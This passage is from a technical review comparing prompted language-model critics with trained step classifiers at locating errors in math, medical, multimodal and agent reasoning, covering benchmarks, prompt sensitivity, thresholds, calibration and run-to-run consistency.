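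The classifier is only 3 points behind gpt-oss-120B at naming the exact step, but this small gap makes it look better at locating errors than it is. The scores are plain accuracies, which also give credit for accepting correct solutions. A checker that accepted every solution would get the same score in all three columns, and the classifier's scores are closer to that pattern than gpt-oss-120B's.

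### Newer models on Hard2Verify

The main studies of proof checking in 2026 compared prompted critics with trained critics and did not include classifiers. They mostly scored whole proofs or individual steps, so few of their results can be compared with the first-error scores above.

In August 2026, *Reasoning Jury* reported step-level scores on Hard2Verify for several newer models. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced F1 at 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. There appears to have been no progress since 2025, when GPT-5 scored 85.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1.

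The prompt is a likely reason. *Reasoning Jury* told critics to report only faults they could describe precisely, which would discourage them from flagging doubtful steps. Claude Opus 4.6 found just 62.5% of the wrong steps. gpt-oss-120B, which was tested in both studies, scored 74.6 with the original prompt and at most about 69 with the new one. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt, level with OpenAI's older model.

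Three copies of gpt-oss-120B reached 82.3 when they first judged each solution separately and then debated their findings. Simply pooling all the critics' objections gave most of the benefit of such juries. Majority voting did far worse, because the critics rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make proofs easier to check by having a language model rewrite them as small blocks. Each block contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each block separately, and a last step traces the faults back to the original text.

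In one solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. When the proof was rewritten to state the earlier result next to the lemma, the critic detected the difference. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs with or without the rewriting, but it falsely flagged 28% fewer steps with the rewriting.

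### University-level proofs and right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Their experts separated the first fatal error from recoverable ones instead of labelling the first error, because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates it. Another model, whose judgements matched the experts' 96.7% of the time, then assessed whether each critic had rejected a proof for the right reason.

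The table gives percentages of valid and invalid proofs, and the balanced F1 when reasons count.

| Prompted critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
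| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

Large, recent models can also be too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best of the 11 models at writing undergraduate proofs, yet it accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs it checked. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 95 valid proofs in the sample that Kong and colleagues analysed, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error.

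On 31 doctoral problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well models write proofs with how well they check them. Models that wrote better proofs rejected more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). These effects largely cancelled out, so proving ability correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21), and the model that writes the best proofs is not a safe default choice of critic.

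Training helped more. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, its balanced F1 for the verdict alone rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. It reached 82.1 under Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, which accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. The model may have seen other proofs of the same problems.

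Assigning partial credit is even harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 48 solutions to six olympiad problems from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance, with large differences penalised most. Two human experts reached 0.76. With standard prompting, no model reached 0.70 even when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. The set is small, but the drop suggests that a critic's success depends partly on someone else having solved the problem first.

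### Research papers

Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. Given the original versions, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, even after eight runs. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, since the authors' notes don't list every fault.

Expert referees explained each error in 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems. The stronger GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it checked rewritten blocks. About three-quarters of its objections were correct in both cases.

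*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measures how many invalid proofs a checker can filter out while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, a limit meant to avoid discarding rare valid proofs. With gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify, the paper's two-stage method, which proposes errors and then tests them, filtered out 84.7% of the invalid solutions, compared with 69.2% for voting. On research-level proofs, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%. The experimenters chose the rejection thresholds using the test data, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs.

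With frontier models in both stages, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions held after revision. The system also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed the error, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review. Critics can therefore find real errors in new research, but nobody knows how many they missed in these papers.

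## Do critics still win on planted errors and outside mathematics?

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify contain natural errors, which models made while trying to solve problems and experts then located. Other benchmarks use planted errors, which their builders create by giving a language model a correct solution and telling it to rewrite it with a chosen kind of mistake. Planting errors takes less work because their locations are known from the start, and it can supply hundreds of examples of each kind of mistake.

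Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Rewriting a step to plant an error can also leave traces, such as a change of style or a phrase that occurs mostly in altered steps. A classifier trained on errors planted the same way can learn these traces and the benchmark's particular criteria for an error, while a prompted critic has had no such training.

### PRMBench is close to a tie

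Song and colleagues released PRMBench in January 2025. They used GPT-4o to plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and accepted over 92% of the changes as reasonable.

The problems fall into nine categories in three groups:

- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and circular arguments.
- **Soundness** covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence.
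- **Sensitivity** covers missing conditions and statements altered so subtly that they still look right. It also includes 165 correct alternative solutions, which test for false alarms.

One of the solutions shows how planting errors can go wrong. The problem is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. From step 8, the altered solution uses the formula for a sum of sines where it needs a product. Step 8 is labeled as the first error, but steps 9 to 11 are correct trigonometry that doesn't help solve the problem. The first false calculation comes at step 12, which in effect replaces sin π/4 with 1. A checker that looks only for false statements would report the first error four steps after the labeled one.

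The same solution ends with the line "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A model solving the problem normally would be unlikely to write this, so the line is a trace of the instruction given to GPT-4o to plant a mistake. As a critic, GPT-4o labelled 15 of the 16 steps correctly, while the classifiers ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd got nine and eight right.

The table gives PRMScores for the whole benchmark and for each group. A PRMScore averages the F1 scores on wrong and right steps. The last column is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker flagged the first wrong step, even if it also flagged an earlier step by mistake.

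| Checker | Type | Overall | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | First error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Critic | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Classifier | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Classifier | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 37.8 |
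| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 63.6 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 40.2 |

The best critics score 0.6 points higher than the best classifier, and all of them score far below the 83.8 that human volunteers reached on a sample. Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 problems to save money, so its score is less certain than the others.

The critics' small lead comes entirely from simplicity, where the 72B classifier flagged 5.4% of the redundant steps and Gemini flagged 47.1%. Part of the gap arises because a critic can be prompted to count redundant steps as wrong, while a classifier keeps the definition of error it learned in training. Monte Carlo labels, for instance, don't penalise a step that is merely redundant, because the right answer can still be reached from it.

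The same two categories explain Gemini's lead on first errors. Across the other six categories that contain errors, Gemini and the 72B classifier both average about 58%, and GPT-4o averages 60%. These averages are calculated from the published figures, treating the eight categories as equal in size, which they nearly are.

PRMBench could favour classifiers trained on PRM800K, because it reuses solutions from that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves such classifiers out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. But any advantage seems small, since the Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K scores only 58.3 on PRMBench, according to *MedPRMBench*.

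Song and colleagues also planted errors in biology, chemistry and physics problems. The 72B classifier scored between 71 and 74 in each subject, although it was trained on mathematics. The best critic scored 54.5 in biology, 51.8 in chemistry and 53.3 in physics. But these tests included only open critics that scored below the classifier on mathematics, so they don't show how GPT-4o or Gemini would have scored.

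### A planted test can favour critics too

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted 20 types of error in 2,995 mathematics solutions. They grouped the types by the kind of reasoning step, such as restating the problem, dividing it into parts or checking a result. The best critic beat the best classifier on all ten types that concern restating, dividing, gathering information and checking, by 0.4 to 16.4 points.

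GPT-4o planted these errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed solutions in which it did not detect an error of the intended type. Both models were also tested as critics, so Gemini was tested on errors it had shown it could detect, at least when told what to look for.

This doesn't explain most of the critics' lead. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the best of the remaining critics (o3-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) still beats every classifier on nine of the ten types. The exception is gathering redundant information, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 58.2 and QwQ-32B scores 55.4.

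### A classifier wins on medical errors

*MedPRMBench*, released in April 2026 and revised since, reports the clearest win for a classifier. The benchmark draws on seven collections of medical questions. Experts wrote some of the correct solutions and language models wrote the rest. Three models took turns planting errors of 14 types, such as inventing a test result, leaving out an allergy check or considering too few diagnoses.

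Eighty-six physicians reviewed the solutions. On 1,000 solutions that two physicians labelled independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps. The final test has 113,910 step labels across 6,500 questions, each with one sound and one flawed solution.

The classifier is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on 6,870 other questions from the same pipeline. It predicts a plus or a minus after each step, with a threshold of 0.5 fixed in advance. The table compares it with several of the 20 prompted critics and with Med-PRM-Reward, a medical classifier trained on other data. All figures come from the flawed solutions.

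| Checker | Type | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps passed | First error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Classifier | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Critic | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Critic | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 67.8 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
| Med-PRM-Reward | Classifier | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
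| QwQ-32B | Critic | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 | 89.9 |

The fine-tuned classifier leads GPT-5.4 by 11 points, though it doesn't find more of the wrong steps. It leads because it flags only 4.8% of correct steps, while GPT-5.4 flags 25.7%. The last column can be misleading on its own. QwQ-32B flags nearly 90% of first errors, but only because it flags almost every step.

Under the stricter rule that no earlier step may be flagged, the fine-tuned classifier locates the first error in 89.0% of the flawed solutions and passes 98.0% of the sound ones, for a balanced F1 of about 93. *MedPRMBench* doesn't report the critics' results under this rule. The first error comes at step 3.2 on average, after about two correct steps. As a rough estimate, if GPT-5.4's false alarms were independent and evenly spread, about half of the flawed solutions would have one before the real error.

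Some of those false alarms may arise because the critics and the labels follow different conventions. The labels mostly depend on which text was changed to plant an error, so an unchanged step that relies on a planted error may still be labeled correct. A critic that rejects such a step would be scored as wrong, while the classifier could learn the labeling convention from its training examples.

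The critics' scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.4 reached 80.6 on a sample of 800 questions when the prompt requested a validity score for every step. The sample differs from the full test, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a better prompt might close part of the gap. Averaging five answers to each question made almost no difference.

### Which medical errors each side misses

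The fine-tuned classifier's success depends heavily on how the error was planted. The table shows the share of wrong steps it flagged for seven of the 14 types of planted error.

| Change made to the correct solution | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Alter a number | 97.5 |
| Insert a distracting detail | 95.5 |
| Insert a redundant step | 94.6 |
| Insert an overconfident claim | 86.3 |
| Remove a safety check | 68.8 |
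| Replace a medical fact | 67.2 |
| Delete a prerequisite step | 53.4 |

The classifier is good at detecting inserted text but much worse at detecting omissions. Critics on Hard2Verify also had trouble with omissions. Replaced facts are hard to detect because the new sentence may look normal to a model that lacks the medical knowledge.

The leading critics did worst on solutions containing redundant steps or distracting details, two of the types the classifier handled best, and comparatively well on those with missing safety checks. Their results are PRMScores for whole solutions, which may contain several types of error, so only the ranking of types can be compared with the classifier's.

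The classifier finds more errors of a given type when it trains on more examples of that type. The share of safety errors it found was 20 percentage points higher when the training set included solutions with safety errors than when similar solutions without such errors replaced them. For missing prerequisites, the gain was 7 points. In both cases, the share of sound solutions it wrongly flagged also rose by 1 to 2 points.

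### How much of the win comes from the shared pipeline?

Classifiers trained on other data score far below 86.6. The best mathematical one in the comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has a PRMScore of 62.7 on the medical test and flags 31.7% of the wrong steps. The Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K flags only 4.7%. Med-PRM-Reward was trained on medical reasoning, but it rejects most of the right steps. All three score well below GPT-5.4, so the win depends on training with the benchmark's own kind of data.

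This training could have taught the classifier some medicine, the benchmark's definitions, or the traces left when errors were planted. Two experiments in *MedPRMBench* suggest that these traces and other surface features matter.

The first experiment gave a simple classifier only the words of a single step, without the question or the rest of the solution. The experimenters matched right and wrong steps by length, position and source, so the classifier could not use these to tell them apart. It still scored 67.6, where guessing would score about 50. Some of this signal reflects real errors. For example, overconfident claims are one of the error types, so words such as "definitively" are part of the error. But a checker can exploit such words without understanding the case.

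In the second experiment, the researchers replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source and left the solution unchanged. The fine-tuned classifier should now reject a previously sound solution, because it describes a different patient. Yet the classifier kept the same verdict on 96.7% of the steps, and even on 96.6% of those whose planted error was to ignore the patient's circumstances.

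The solutions repeat many details from the question, so a classifier can find contradictions without reading the question. Even so, this result suggests that the classifier mainly judges whether the text of the solution looks right, rather than whether the reasoning fits the patient.

The classifier found 81.3% of the wrong steps in expert-written solutions and 69.1% in model-written ones. *MedPRMBench* takes this as evidence that the classifier doesn't just recognise altered model text. However, a step rewritten by a model might stand out more in a solution written by a person. The errors in the expert-written solutions may also be easier to find, since four of six open critics did better on those solutions too, without having trained on planted errors.

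Training the classifier without the physicians' review lowered its score only from 86.5 to 84.8 (both averages of three runs). It had a larger effect on false alarms, raising the share of sound solutions with at least one false alarm from 2.1% to 5.6%.

### The medical classifier also works on mathematics

The classifier can also detect natural errors in mathematics, which suggests that it learned more than traces of the medical pipeline. With no further training, it scores 55.3 on ProcessBench, which is not statistically different from the 56.5 scored by the Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K. On PRMBench it scores 64.3, higher than six of the nine mathematical classifiers in the comparison.

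Before the medical training, the same model scored 10.8 on ProcessBench. This baseline exaggerates the gain, because the untrained model judged each step with a single plus or minus, without writing a critique. On natural mathematical errors, the medical training brings the 8B model only to about the level that Sun and colleagues measured for the smaller Qwen3-4B as a prompted critic with thinking off.

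Transfer also depends on the base model. A Llama-3.1-8B classifier trained the same way scored slightly higher on the medical test, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. A high score on planted errors is therefore a poor predictor of performance on natural ones.

The medical result shows that a small classifier can beat much larger critics when its training data closely matches the errors it is tested on. The experiments with single steps and swapped questions give reason to doubt that it would keep this lead on errors that models make naturally. *MedPRMBench* proposes a set of natural errors labelled by physicians, which would test this directly.

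### Natural errors in problems with images

The errors in VisualProcessBench are natural, so a classifier can't use traces of planting to find them. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,866 solutions that four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for problems with images. Annotators with at least a university degree labelled all 26,950 steps. Checkers have to find every wrong step, and their score is calculated the same way as PRMScore.

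Wang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter classifier, VisualPRM, on about 400,000 solutions with hard Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations per step. Despite these lenient labels, VisualPRM scored 62.0, above GPT-4o and about level with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most open critics scored close to chance. The later 7-billion-parameter classifier in *Athena* (2025) scored 3.9 points higher than VisualPRM and beat the proprietary critics in that paper's comparison.

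A trained classifier can therefore match or beat prompted critics on natural errors too, even when its training labels and the test labels come from different procedures. But the critics were models from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning models have improved greatly since then. Thirteen people labelled VisualProcessBench in three days, at about 73 solutions per person per day, which is far faster than the pace on Hard2Verify. Checkers may therefore be closer to the ceiling on VisualProcessBench than their scores suggest.

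### Finding the step where an agent failed

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, often together with other agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which the checker must name the step whose mistake caused the failure. Runs average 9 steps in one part of the benchmark and 29 in the other.

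Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, compared prompted critics with a very simple kind of step classifier, a linear probe. They ran each transcript through a small language model without changing its weights and took the internal vector x at the last token of every step. The probe then computed

s(x) = w · x + b,

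where x has first been rescaled, and w and b are learned from runs with a known failing step. The step with the highest score was the verdict. A probe needs no threshold here, because every run contains a failure. For the same reason, the test can't measure false alarms on successful runs.

The table shows how often each checker named the right step.

| Checker | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
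| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of three prompts | 14.3 | 7.1 |

With the same 7B model, the probe found the failing step more than three times as often as any prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. They brought some of it out by strengthening the link between the parts of the network that attend to the failing step and those that write the answer. This raised the 7B model's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones. Training examples guided both the probe and this intervention, though, so the model may not have contained the answer without them.

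The best prompted critics still beat the best probes, by 5 points on short runs and 11 on long ones. Both gaps are uncertain because the percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long test runs, so each gap amounts to three runs. The researchers trained probes at two places in every layer of the network, and picking the best of dozens on so few runs could inflate the best probe's score. A classifier with all its weights trained might do better than a probe, but this comparison did not include one.

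The comparison is still missing for computer code. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that classifiers trained on mathematics were about as good as those trained on code at choosing among finished programs. The study did not include prompted critics or test whether the classifiers could locate errors.

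## How dependable is each kind of verdict?

Users can't judge from a checker's average score how far to trust a single verdict. A critic may give a different answer if the prompt changes or it is run again, and it may identify the faulty step for a bad reason. A classifier's answers are more stable, but they depend on a threshold that someone has to choose.

### Critiques without a verdict

Untrained critics sometimes give no usable verdict because they solve the problem instead of checking it, answer in the wrong format, or loop until they run out of tokens. In tests by Khalifa and colleagues, accurate checks by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, so a much longer check may be unreliable.

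Missing verdicts probably explain why QwQ-32B-Preview gained so much from voting, and they probably affected Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct too. Zheng and colleagues tested the latter on the GSM8K subset with one greedy critique per solution and with a vote over eight sampled critiques. Voting raised the share of sound solutions it approved from 20.2% to 100%, and the share of the 207 errors it located from 0% to 7.7%. A critic that approves every sound solution by vote is unlikely to have raised false alarms on four-fifths of them in a single run, so most of its greedy critiques probably ended without a verdict.

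A missing verdict is also easier to handle than a wrong one, because a script can detect it and ask again.

Other failures produce a verdict that looks normal. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120B had accepted. In one, the critic repeated the proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it made up the missing justification and treated the proof as complete. Both kinds of failure occurred in every model they examined.

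### The wording of the prompt

Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instruction could move a critic's balanced F1 by 3 to 4 points. That is as large as many of the gaps between checkers on ProcessBench, so a small lead measured with a single prompt is weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

Larger changes have larger effects. Naik and colleagues gave six models three prompts for judging whole Olympiad proofs. One contained minimal instructions, one demanded a strict check of each step, and one supplied a grading scheme. The strict prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. (Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected.)

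With the strict prompt, most models caught nearly every flawed proof but also rejected many valid ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may overlook how the wider structure of a proof can resolve an apparent inconsistency in one of its steps.

A coding agent searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It produced 12 prompts, and for nearly every proof at least one of them led the model to the error. The strictest prompt alone found the errors in 108 proofs. The model therefore had most of the mathematical ability it needed, but no single prompt brought all of it out. The prompts also raised false alarms on up to 37.3% of valid proofs.

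### Asking for an index or for a label on every step

The form of the answer also matters, as the opposite results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-OSS-36B showed earlier. Labelling every step instead of naming an index raised balanced F1 for 12 of the 23 critics that Pandit and colleagues tested and lowered it for the other 11. The table shows five of these critics, with the index result before the arrow and the step-label result after it. The shares for step labels are calculated from the published averages.

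| Critic | Balanced F1 | Errors located | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 62.7 → 67.7 | 78.6 → 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 52.5 → 51.3 | 52.4 → 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 39.9 → 42.4 | 52.4 → 90.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 30.4 → 20.3 | 88.1 → 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 16.4 → 10.7 | 10.1 → 5.7 | 42.9 → 90.5 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the critic is capable enough. But Gemini located slightly fewer errors when it labelled every step. Its whole gain came from approving more sound solutions, which 19 of the 23 critics did. Seed-OSS-36B already approved too readily, so the same shift towards approval hurt it more than it helped.

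The wording of the two requests may explain part of this. In the index prompt, the critic's task is "to identify the first incorrect step", which could imply that one exists. The benchmark has only 42 sound solutions, so each one changes the last column by 2.4 points, but gains of 30 or 40 points are too large to be noise.

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found the opposite with older models, which raised more false alarms when they judged every step. A format's effect on one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the next.

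### Critics that accuse and critics that approve

Weak critics can fail in opposite directions on the same solutions. On GSM8K, when a vote over eight critiques decided each verdict, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only 6.2% of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed all of them.

A critic's bias determines which of its verdicts are dependable. When the Coder model reported an error on this subset, the solution was always flawed, though the error was not necessarily in the step it named. Its approvals were almost no evidence that a solution was sound. It approved all 193 sound solutions and possibly as many as 191 of the 207 flawed ones, so perhaps only about half of the solutions it approved were sound.

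A critic's bias can also change with the way it is run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 66.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions with a single greedy critique, but 33.2% with the vote. Anyone who changes the prompt, the answer format or the sampling therefore needs to measure the critic's false alarms again.

### Setting a classifier's threshold

A step classifier has no prompt to reword. Moving its threshold changes its bias but not its scores, so the classifier doesn't need to be run again.

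The table shows how this adjustment changed the results for the two Skywork classifiers. Zheng and colleagues obtained the results before the arrow with the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, and those after it with the best threshold for each subset.

| Classifier | Subset | Errors located | Sound solutions passed | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | MATH | 43.8 → 44.1 | 69.2 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 54.4 |
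| Skywork-PRM-7B | OlympiadBench | 17.9 → 18.9 | 31.9 → 48.1 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Omni-MATH | 14.0 → 14.4 | 41.9 → 58.1 | 21.0 → 23.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | MATH | 37.9 → 38.2 | 65.3 → 70.4 | 48.0 → 49.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 15.4 → 15.3 | 26.0 → 47.5 | 19.3 → 23.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Omni-MATH | 13.6 → 14.0 | 32.8 → 58.5 | 19.2 → 22.6 |

Balanced F1 rose only slightly, as noted earlier, but the classifiers' behaviour changed a lot. On the two Olympiad-level subsets, they accepted 16 to 26 percentage points more of the error-free solutions than they had with the GSM8K threshold. That threshold was far too strict for these subsets, and a user who relied on it would have seen many false alarms.

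More lenient thresholds did not reduce the share of errors located, because a false alarm on an early step also keeps a real error further on from being reported. Suppose a classifier gives 0.45 to step 2, which is right, and 0.30 to step 6, which is wrong, and scores every other step above 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 returns step 2, a threshold of 0.4 returns step 6, the correct answer, and a threshold of 0.2 returns −1. Lowering the threshold therefore uncovers some errors and misses others, and for the Skywork models the two effects nearly cancelled out.

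Pandit and colleagues tried 17 thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for each classifier on their benchmark and report that performance can vary considerably with the threshold. They picked the one that gave the best balance across three tasks: judging steps, judging whole solutions and locating the first error. Some classifiers might have located more errors with a threshold chosen for that task alone, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one with GPT-5 on frontier proofs.

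Fitting a classifier's threshold on a small sample may not help if its scores already suit the material. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) repeated the ProcessBench test of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and got 73.0, close to the published 73.5. When they fitted the threshold on 100 labelled solutions and tested the classifier on others, it averaged 72.2.

Critics can also have a threshold if the user runs them several times and counts the approvals. Naik and colleagues built a judge from 12 calls to the same model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. As with a classifier, choosing the threshold required labelled examples. But each verdict also took 12 calls, and the count can take only 13 values.

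### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

A classifier's score looks like a probability. If it is one, about 90% of the steps that score around 0.9 should be right. A classifier with this property is well calibrated, and a user could choose a threshold by deciding how much risk to accept.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting scores into bins and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its items that are right. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

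ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share right in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and n is the total. Suppose that 100 steps score 0.9 on average and 80 of them are right, while another 100 score 0.2 on average and 10 are right. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for a company that sells AI models and were mainly testing their own, measured calibration on 16,548 steps from ProcessBench. They asked a general model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether each step was correct and read the probability of its answer without letting it write a critique. The expected calibration error was 0.211, meaning that the model's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so its raw probabilities were far from reliable.

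They then corrected the probabilities with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

Fitting a and b on 100 labelled solutions reduced the ECE to 0.015. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an ECE of 0.012 after the same fitting. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't give its uncorrected ECE, so we can't tell from this experiment whether trained classifiers are better calibrated to begin with. The results do show that a small labelled sample can remove most of the calibration error for either kind of checker on familiar material.

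A well-calibrated checker can still fail to find errors. If 80% of all steps are right, a checker that scores every step 0.8 has an ECE of zero but can't locate a single error. The correction above doesn't change the order of the scores when a is positive, so it can't help a checker tell right steps from wrong ones. The classifier was slightly better at telling them apart. It scored a randomly chosen right step above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the prompted model.

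Calibration can also break down when the problems get harder. Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected their own model using problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that a small model mostly failed, the corrected model gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) report a much larger calibration error for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They compared its scores with how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from the same step. For solutions by a 7B Qwen model, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.098 on MATH problems and 0.355 on AIME competition problems, and the scores were mostly too high. Standard corrections often failed on the AIME problems, but retraining the scoring head on sampled continuations lowered the ECE there to 0.098.

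This evidence is less relevant to locating errors than it appears, because Park and colleagues measured the chance of eventual success rather than whether a step is right. The 7B model solved only about 9% of the AIME problems, so by their measure a high score on a correct opening step is usually overconfident.

Khalifa and colleagues found that trained critics that write a critique before judging give scores clustered near 0 and 1. They took each score from the probability of a word such as "yes" or "no". Once a critic has written that a step is wrong, "no" is almost certain to follow, however weak the argument. The probability therefore mostly reflects the critique's conclusion and gives little idea of whether that conclusion is right. Running the critic several times and counting its verdicts gives a more graded measure of confidence.

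### Would a second run give the same verdict?

A critic's verdict can change between runs even with greedy decoding, which is meant to prevent this.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, with identical inputs and random sampling turned off. It gave the same verdict every time for 40 pairs. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. A likely cause is that servers process requests in varying groups, which changes the rounding in the model's calculations. This can change a word in the model's output, and in a long text, one changed word can alter everything after it.

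Rounding can also affect a hosted classifier's verdicts, but only near the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a commercial model that returns a probability, using a set of graded chemistry answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five runs, and all of those had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. A user can therefore see in advance which verdicts are likely to change. In the same paper, a language-model judge gave the same verdict in both of its runs on 71 of 82 items.

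Naik and colleagues asked each critic to judge each mathematical proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. Small open models were up to about 25% less consistent than frontier ones, although their accuracy was at most about 10% lower. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of one set of proofs. Combining 12 calls into each verdict raised this to 92.0%, and more reasoning effort also made verdicts more consistent.

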